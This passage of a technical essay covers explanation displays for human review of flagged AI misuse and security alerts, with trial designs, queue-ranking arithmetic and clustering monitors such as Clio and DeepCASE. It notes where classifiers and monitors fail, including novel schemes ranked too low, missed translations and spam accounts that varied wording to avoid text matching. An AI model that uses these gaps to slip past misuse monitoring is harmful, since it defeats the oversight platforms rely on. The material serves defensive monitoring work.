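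In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) tested four feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. They did not test explanations based on neighbours. The alerts came from the security centre at Tallinn University of Technology, whose analysts named the five features they considered most important. On average, 68 per cent of these were among the top five features identified by DeepLIFT, the best method, compared with 34 per cent for the worst.

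This agreement shows that analysts find the explanations plausible. The researchers didn't measure whether analysts made better decisions with them, and the model classified 99.6 per cent of the test alerts correctly, so it made few errors for analysts to catch. Three of the analysts' five features describe how an alert compares with earlier ones, which is encouraging for neighbour explanations because it means these analysts already use resemblance to past cases.

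There is even less evidence on unfamiliar items. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that, across three tasks, people with AI assistance performed clearly differently on items like the training data than on items unlike it. Interactive explanations made the assistance seem more useful to people but may have reinforced their biases. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested their classifiers on unusual images but did not test people on them. The blurred and snowy photographs in the 2024 experiment were out-of-distribution, but they still showed known classes. None of these studies showed people the neighbours of an item whose class was missing from the stored examples.

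### The missing trial

A company could run the missing experiment on closed, fully investigated cases, so that no real account depends on the result. The experiment would compare four displays.

| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The freight-company conversation, marked only as flagged |
| Nearest class | "Closest known class: credential phishing, 6 of 10 neighbours" |
| Several classes with differences | "Phishing 6, fake invoice 3, technical-support scam 1, or none of these. Unlike typical phishing, the page opens a chatbot" |
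| Deliberately wrong class | An ordinary fake invoice, with the line "closest known class: technical-support scam, 6 of 10 neighbours" |

The first three displays each need their own group of reviewers, assigned at random within levels of experience. The deliberately wrong names should be mixed into the nearest-class group's cases, because a separate group that saw only wrong names would soon stop reading them.

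Each reviewer gets 60 cases, 40 known and 20 novel. In the nearest-class group, 8 of the 40 known cases carry a deliberately wrong name, and these cases differ between reviewers. To create the novel cases, the team holds out whole classes, as in the last of the six tests, and draws the 20 cases from at least ten schemes. Reviewers must not have worked on those schemes, or they will recognise them whatever the screen shows. The company should tell everyone beforehand that some names will be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones were.

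For a known item, a decision is correct if the reviewer chooses the right class and the right action. For a novel item, the reviewer has to conclude that no known class fits and describe the harm that investigators found. Two people who don't know which display the reviewer saw should score those descriptions. Known and novel items get separate scores.

The team should report review time for correct decisions separately, because wrongly closing the freight-company case in two minutes would otherwise make a reviewer look efficient. Before the trial, investigators should mark the severe cases, and the team should then count how many of these each reviewer closes or sends to an ordinary queue.

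On known items, the baseline is how well reviewers decide with no explanation. Comparing the nearest-class display with that baseline shows how much the name helps, and comparing a deliberately wrong name with it shows how strongly a name anchors reviewers. On novel items, the nearest class is always wrong, so comparing its display with no explanation directly measures the harm from naming it. Comparing the nearest-class display with the display of several classes tests whether showing rival classes still helps when all of them are wrong. With enough reviewers, the team could also show a random class for some novel items. If reviewers did just as well with the random class, the nearest class's resemblance to the item would not be helping them.

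The main trial should not ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Some researchers do this to count changes of mind in each direction, but Chen and colleagues point out that committing to an answer may itself reduce anchoring on the AI's. Asking first is worth testing separately as a remedy for anchoring, along with prompts such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?", which *Beyond Explainable AI* suggests.

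### How many reviewers it needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. Suppose reviewers with the nearest class get 35 per cent of novel items right, and the company wants to detect a rise to 50 per cent with several classes. That is a smaller gain than the 27 points in *PCNN*, because the right class is now missing. Then n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.25) ÷ 0.0225, or 167.

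Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, since some people are more suspicious than others. If each reviewer makes m relevant decisions and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between reviewers, n has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes that ρ = 0.1 and that ten of each reviewer's 60 cases are severe.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Independent decisions | Factor | Reviewers per group |
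|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel items decided correctly | 35% to 50% | 167 | 2.9 | 25 |
| Severe cases missed | 10% to 20% | 196 | 1.9 | 38 |

The trial should have enough reviewers to detect a rise in missed severe cases. With only 25 reviewers per group, it would fail to detect a doubling more than a third of the time. Three groups of 38 would mean 114 reviewers and 6,840 reviews, or 570 hours at five minutes per review. That is a lot of staff time, but a company that reviews accounts continuously could spread it over several weeks.

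The value of ρ is a guess. In the bird experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, individual scores over 30 photographs varied about as much as chance alone would produce, which suggests a low value. But a suspicious person does better on wrong labels and worse on right ones, so an overall score can hide large differences between people. With ρ = 0.2, the two rows would need 41 and 55 reviewers per group. A pilot is the best way to estimate ρ. In the 600-person experiment, the researchers resampled the answers of 30 pilot participants to simulate trials of different sizes, and their analysis also allowed for differences between participants. A misuse trial should allow for differences between cases too, since a few very easy novel items could otherwise decide the result.

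The team should choose one main comparison in advance. Testing all three pairs of groups, with a standard correction for the extra chances of a false positive, would take about a third more reviewers.

### Language models as stand-in reviewers

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes first giving the explanations to language models, which is cheaper, to see which ones help the models most. The paper ran 14 models through adaptations of five human studies and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), agreement averaged 0.65.

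A model can rank two displays in the same order as people do even if it behaves quite differently from them. Suppose people score 10 points higher with one display than with the other. The model will rank them the same way as long as its error (its score minus people's) differs by less than 10 points between the displays. For example, if it scores 20 points too high with both, the order doesn't change. When people's scores differ only slightly between the displays, a small difference in the model's error can reverse the order.

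One of the five studies was the income task by Chen and colleagues, which had three conditions: no AI, important features and two neighbours. The models' average score was 0.67, and all scored above zero. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because three conditions have only six possible orders and half of them score at least 0.5. Only four models matched the human order exactly. The human order is also uncertain, since the scores without AI and with important features differed by half a point among 13 people.

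In the profession task, the models read biographies so well unaided that explanations could do little to help, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis. This problem matters more for misuse reports, which are also text. If a model spots the chatbot scheme from the conversation alone, testing it can't show how the explanation "credential phishing" would affect a person who hasn't spotted the scheme.

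Rankings also leave out the sizes of the effects. The case for rival classes depends on whether catching 27 percentage points more of the errors is worth wrongly doubting 11 points more of the correct labels, which can't be judged from a ranking. More runs don't help either, because repeated runs of one model don't reproduce the differences between a cautious reviewer and a hurried one. With 100 runs, the models' comparisons between displays matched their own full results about 93 per cent of the time, but this shows only that each model is consistent with itself.

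Kenny and colleagues recommend simulated participants as a complement to user testing, not a replacement. A misuse team could use them to cut a dozen draft displays to three before asking for 570 hours of reviewers' time. The drafts should include the display with the deliberately wrong class. If the simulated reviewers do just as well with a wrong name as with no name, the name is not anchoring them, and their ranking of the other displays is little evidence of which one would protect a person from anchoring.

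## Ordering the queue and adding new classes

A company with more flagged items than its reviewers can read has to decide which to open first, and the nearest known class is easy to sort by. The explanation then affects an item's place in the queue before any reviewer has seen it, so a wrong class can put a dangerous item so far down that nobody opens it.

### Three ways to sort

Suppose a company gives each known class a severity score and estimates the chance that each flagged item is novel. It assumes a severity of 20 for novel items, higher than for any known class, because it has no safeguards against schemes it hasn't seen. The expected harm of an item is then

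> (1 − chance of novelty) × severity of the nearest class + chance of novelty × 20

| Item | Nearest class | Severity of that class | Chance of novelty | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bulk spam | 1 | 30% | 6.7 |
| 2 | Credential phishing | 5 | 5% | 5.75 |
| 3 | Malware development | 15 | 1% | 15.05 |

The expected harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 for item 1 and 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.75 for item 2. Sorting by the severity of the nearest class gives the order 3, 2, 1, which puts the item most likely to be novel last. Sorting by distance from all known classes gives 1, 2, 3 if distance tracks novelty, which puts the probable malware last. Sorting by expected harm gives 3, 1, 2, which puts the probable malware first and the item most likely to be novel second.

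Of item 1's 6.7 points, 6 come from the chance that it is novel and only 0.7 from its resemblance to spam. "Closest known class: bulk spam" would therefore be a false explanation of why the item is near the top of the queue. An accurate display would show the two parts of the score separately.

Severity is probably the usual way to order the queue. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that analysts who face a long stream of mostly false alerts start skimming by severity, and that skilled attackers can exploit the gaps this leaves. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, measured how well severity and four other rules rank real attacks above false alarms. They used eight sets of alerts, seven of them from simulated networks.

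| Ranking rule | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Severity of the detection rule that fired | 0.72 |
| Rarity of the alert type over a day | 0.48 |
| Number of different rules that fired on one machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Weighted combination of five rules | 0.92 |

In one set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were real. An analyst with time to check a tenth of the alerts would have found 50 of the real ones using the combined ranking, but only about 8 by sorting on severity. Uetz and colleagues chose the weights for each set using only the other seven, so the result is not due to tuning on the test data.

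Rarity is the closest of these rules to sorting by distance, though it counts how often an alert type occurs rather than measuring a position in a latent space. Its average includes extreme results, such as 0.99 and 0.07 on two sets of alerts from the same simulated company under the same attack. In the second set, the attack caused a third of the alerts, many of them repeats of the same type, so the rule rated them as less suspicious than most of the harmless alerts. A queue sorted by distance could also rank serious misuse too low if most of it is of familiar kinds and most odd items are harmless.

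The combined ranking also used alerts that arrived after the one it was scoring. With only earlier alerts, its average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A misuse team should therefore recalculate an item's priority as new activity appears on the account, instead of setting it once when the flag arrives.

Review time can change the order again. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review, but novel items probably take longer because the reviewer has no standard checks to run. If item 1 takes 30 minutes and item 2 takes 10, a reviewer covers 0.22 points of expected harm per minute on item 1 and 0.58 on item 2.

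### Where the chance of novelty comes from

A company can estimate the chance that an item is novel from its own closed cases. It sorts investigated items into bands by their distance from the known classes and counts how many in each band turned out to be novel. If 6 of the 20 items in item 1's band were novel, the estimate for item 1 is 30 per cent.

But with only twenty cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for item 1's chance of novelty runs from about 12 to 54 per cent, which puts its expected harm anywhere between 3.3 and 11.3. Item 2, at 5.75, could easily belong ahead of it, since the two tie when item 1's chance of novelty is 25 per cent. Narrowing the estimate to within 5 points either way would take about 320 investigated cases in that band alone.

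The estimate also goes out of date. If novel items rise from 10 to 30 per cent of everything flagged, and the distances of known and novel items are distributed as before, then a distance that used to mean a 30 per cent chance that an item is novel now means a 62 per cent chance. This nearly doubles item 1's expected harm, to 12.8.

The severity of 20 is also a guess. If it were below 16.2, item 2 would go back ahead of item 1. A company could instead use the average severity of schemes that were new when its investigators found them, but that average would probably be too high because investigators are more likely to have found the serious ones.

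Scores in the right order are enough for a ranking, but estimating expected harm requires accurate probabilities. Uetz and colleagues also tested their scores as probabilities, and the scores mostly did better than a constant guess of 0.5. On one of the eight sets, they did worse when each type of alert had equal weight. The task was to tell attacks from false alarms, which is probably easier than telling new misuse from old.

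None of these sorting rules helps with an item like the freight-company account when the encoder has lost the feature that makes it new. The item is close to phishing, so its estimated chance of being new is low, and all three rules treat it as ordinary phishing. A company can partly protect itself by reserving a fixed share of its reviewers' time, perhaps a tenth, for items drawn at random from the whole queue.

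### Grouping items with each other

A single unexplained item gives a reviewer little to work with, but thirty that resemble each other can reveal a scheme. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
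2. A general-purpose text encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the answers into groups that lie close together.
4. Claude reads samples from each group, writes a title and a summary, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.

Clio doesn't need misuse labels at any step, so it can group conversations around a scheme that has no name yet. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The categories were everyday topics, so the test shows that the grouping is sound but not that it catches new misuse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

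For research, Clio discards groups that come from only a few accounts. For safety work, Anthropic turns that protection off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. They found three kinds of coordinated misuse this way:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were running a spam operation.
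- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit roleplay.
- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

In the first case, a nearest-known-class explanation would have failed for every item, because each conversation was an ordinary request for keywords. The evidence of misuse was the number of accounts making that request. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the spam accounts did almost nothing else, and they appeared on Clio's map as a group with few links to other uses. Some of the operations had also varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text.

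The question in the first step determines what counts as similar, much as labels do when a team trains an encoder. If the question is what task the user wants done, the freight-company account would be grouped with IT departments writing notices to staff. Asking what happens to the information people enter would separate them, if the conversation contains the answer. Even then, one account would not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a pattern is absent.

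Anthropic has continued to develop the approach. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues apply layered summaries to sessions in which Claude operates a computer. They call the work early research. Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic has let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use it to study conversations from April and May 2026.

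### What the groups showed about classifier errors

Clustering can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers that fill the queue. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (correlation 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed helped identify possible classifier mistakes.

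The classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of people asking for help with their CVs, apparently because CVs are full of personal details. They had also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

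If every stored example is misuse, the nearest class to a wrongly flagged CV might be identity theft. A company should therefore store examples of common false alarms as their own classes, so that the explanation can read "closest known class: job application, usually harmless". The missed conversations are harder to deal with, because an item that no classifier flags never gets an explanation.

This comparison treats the model's rating as correct. If the rating model and the classifiers both miss something, the group looks fine on both measures. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe the system's output as a source of leads.

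### Measured savings in security operations

Companies that monitor networks have used grouping to cut the number of alerts their analysts read. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues) describes a system that looks at each security event together with up to ten earlier events on the same machine. A neural network learns which earlier events help to predict the current one, and DeepCASE groups events whose important predecessors are similar. An analyst reads ten examples from each group and gives the whole group the highest risk level found among them. DeepCASE then applies that label to later events that match the group.

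The DeepCASE test covered 10.5 million events from 20 organisations. In the first month, 94 per cent of about 2 million events fell into 1,642 groups. Analysts would have to read ten examples from each group, or 16,420 events, plus the 110,900 events that fitted no group, which made up 87 per cent of the remaining work. Over the following months, DeepCASE labelled 87 per cent of events without help and cut the total workload by 90.5 per cent.

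That figure comes from applying past labels to recorded events, not from timing analysts at work. It also excludes work on events that DeepCASE labelled automatically, including about 164,000 that it marked as high risk or as attacks. If analysts opened all of those 164,000, the saving would be about 88 per cent. Showing one alert per day for repeats of the same event would save nearly as much (87.8 per cent), but that rule underestimated the risk of 1.34 per cent of events, while DeepCASE did so for only 47 of 6.1 million.

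DeepCASE achieved this by often overstating risk. Of the 150,615 events it labelled high risk, only 3,419 (2.3 per cent) were high risk, and most of the rest were harmless. A likely cause is its rule of labelling a mixed group by its riskiest member. Only 14.5 per cent of the groups were mixed, but they contained a third of the grouped events. If a misuse team sorted its queue by labels like these, ordinary items would fill the top.

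In one of the 47 underestimated cases, DeepCASE labelled the first sighting of a backdoor called Bladabindi as harmless because the machine had no earlier events to provide context. This case matters here because new kinds of misuse often appear the same way, as the first activity on a new account.

In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepCASE on alerts from an educational institution, with ten replayed attacks mixed in. They compared the earlier events that DeepCASE treated as important with those an expert picked. On unfiltered alerts, about 30 per cent of its explanations had little in common with the expert's. Agreement with an expert is closer to a test of plausibility, though they call it a test of correctness. A second expert agreed with the first only about as much as DeepCASE did.

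When the researchers switched off the noisiest detection rules, the explanations improved, and that step alone removed 99.6 per cent of the irrelevant alerts. A misuse team should probably fix classifiers that keep flagging CVs before building anything to group the results.

### When a group becomes a class

A group of unexplained items can be useful before it has a name. The reviewer might see "fits no known class; resembles 14 other unexplained accounts, the first from 3 November". This explanation is faithful but limited, and a sensible next step is to read a few of the 14.

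Turning groups into classes automatically is risky. In *LLM-based Continuous Intrusion Detection Framework for Next-Gen Networks*, Adjewa, Esseghir and Merghem-Boulahia (2024) clustered unknown network attacks and added every cluster to their classifier as a new class. A batch with two types of attack became four classes. The updated classifier also began assigning some attacks from an existing class to one of the new ones, though a later update partly corrected this. Final overall accuracy was still 95.6 per cent, but a reviewer shown "new class 3" would learn nothing about what the attack does.

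People should therefore decide when a group becomes a class. These conditions are a reasonable start, not an established standard:

- Investigators have closed at least 20 of the cases, from at least three unrelated operators, so that the class describes a scheme and not one person's habits.
- The cases share a harm that a reviewer could act on, and not only their wording.
- Two people who sort a mixture of these cases and the nearest known class, working separately, mostly agree.
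- The team has set some cases aside for testing, with no operator on both sides of the split.

The quickest way to add a class is to store its examples without retraining the encoder, and this seems to provide most of the benefit of updating. When van Ede and colleagues updated DeepCASE with new data, the share of events it could handle rose from 87.4 per cent to 93.3 per cent with monthly updates and 94.2 per cent with daily ones. The gain came from the newly labelled groups. Retraining the network sometimes made it less confident, because it had to allow for more possible events in the same context.

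If the encoder has dropped the feature that defines a new class, the team has to retrain the encoder with the new label, not just store examples. In the two-feature example, twenty stored cases of covert data collection would sit beside phishing, and some would be among the nearest neighbours of real phishing accounts in that area. Retraining moves every item, so the team must also recalculate all the stored positions, centroids and cut-offs, and check that accuracy on the old classes has not fallen.

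### How a wrong name becomes a label

Reviewers' decisions usually become the next round of training data, and reviewers tend to accept a label they have been shown. Suppose 100 accounts run the freight-company scheme in one month, and the display wrongly labels them all as credential phishing. In the bird experiment, laypeople who saw the nearest photographs accepted about two thirds of wrong labels. If reviewers do the same, about 67 of the accounts will be stored as phishing.

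The next month, a new account running the scheme lands among those 67. The explanation now reads "10 of 10 neighbours" instead of "6 of 10", so it looks stronger because of the earlier mistake. If the company retrains, the loss pulls the scheme and real phishing together, which further trains the encoder to ignore purpose. The phishing class also becomes more spread out, so a rejection test based on that spread accepts more accounts. Meanwhile, the company's accuracy figures improve, because they measure how often reviewers agree with the name.

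The order of the queue can have a similar effect even when reviewers make no wrong decisions. If novel items near a low-severity class stay at the bottom, nobody investigates them, and the stored data never contain an example that would raise their priority. Ndichu and colleagues describe a normal workflow in which analysts' feedback informs later filtering, so an error at one stage can affect what reviewers see at the next.

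The team can break the loop with blind labelling. Each month it draws perhaps 200 flagged items at random, including items with and without names and items from the bottom of the queue. Two reviewers label each item separately without seeing the nearest class, the score or its place in the queue, and a third labels it using the normal display. If the two blind reviewers disagree with each other on 10 per cent of items, and each disagrees with the third on 18 per cent, the display probably caused the extra 8 points. The team needs the comparison between the blind reviewers because, as Teuwen and colleagues found, experts often disagree even when nothing has influenced them.

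The sample reveals the problem, but it prevents copying only if the company also restricts its training data. The company should train on blind labels and on cases where investigators established what happened, and leave out labels from reviewers who simply accepted the name. This leaves less training data. A class that makes up 0.5 per cent of flagged items would gain about one blind example a month from the sample, so the team would have to find more cases of rare classes and have someone label those blind too.

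### What to log each month

| Figure | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Share of items with the name withheld, by nearest class | A new scheme, a known scheme that has changed, or a change in the product |
| Share of the blind sample that is novel | More or less new misuse, whatever the rejection test reports |
| Share of items that proved novel in each band of estimated chance | The chances behind the expected-harm scores are out of date |
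| Extra disagreement between blind reviewers and those who saw the name | The display is influencing more decisions |
| Severe cases that the random draw finds in the bottom half of the queue | The sorting rule is missing serious harm |
| Share of items that nobody reviewed, and accuracy late in a shift | Reviewers have too much to read |
| Days from a group's first item to its becoming a class | Investigators are falling behind new schemes |
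| Accuracy for each old class on a fixed set of test cases | Retraining has damaged a class that used to work |

The team should calculate these by training on earlier items and testing on later ones, as Ndichu and colleagues recommend for alert filters. They also recommend judging a ranking by the number of cases reviewers can handle in a day, and comparing it with sorting by severity alone.

With 1,000 flagged items a month, the share of withheld names could easily rise from 12.5 to 14 per cent by chance, but a rise to 17 per cent would be worth investigating. To find the cause, the team can read the withheld items in the blind sample, which at that rate would number about 34 out of 200.
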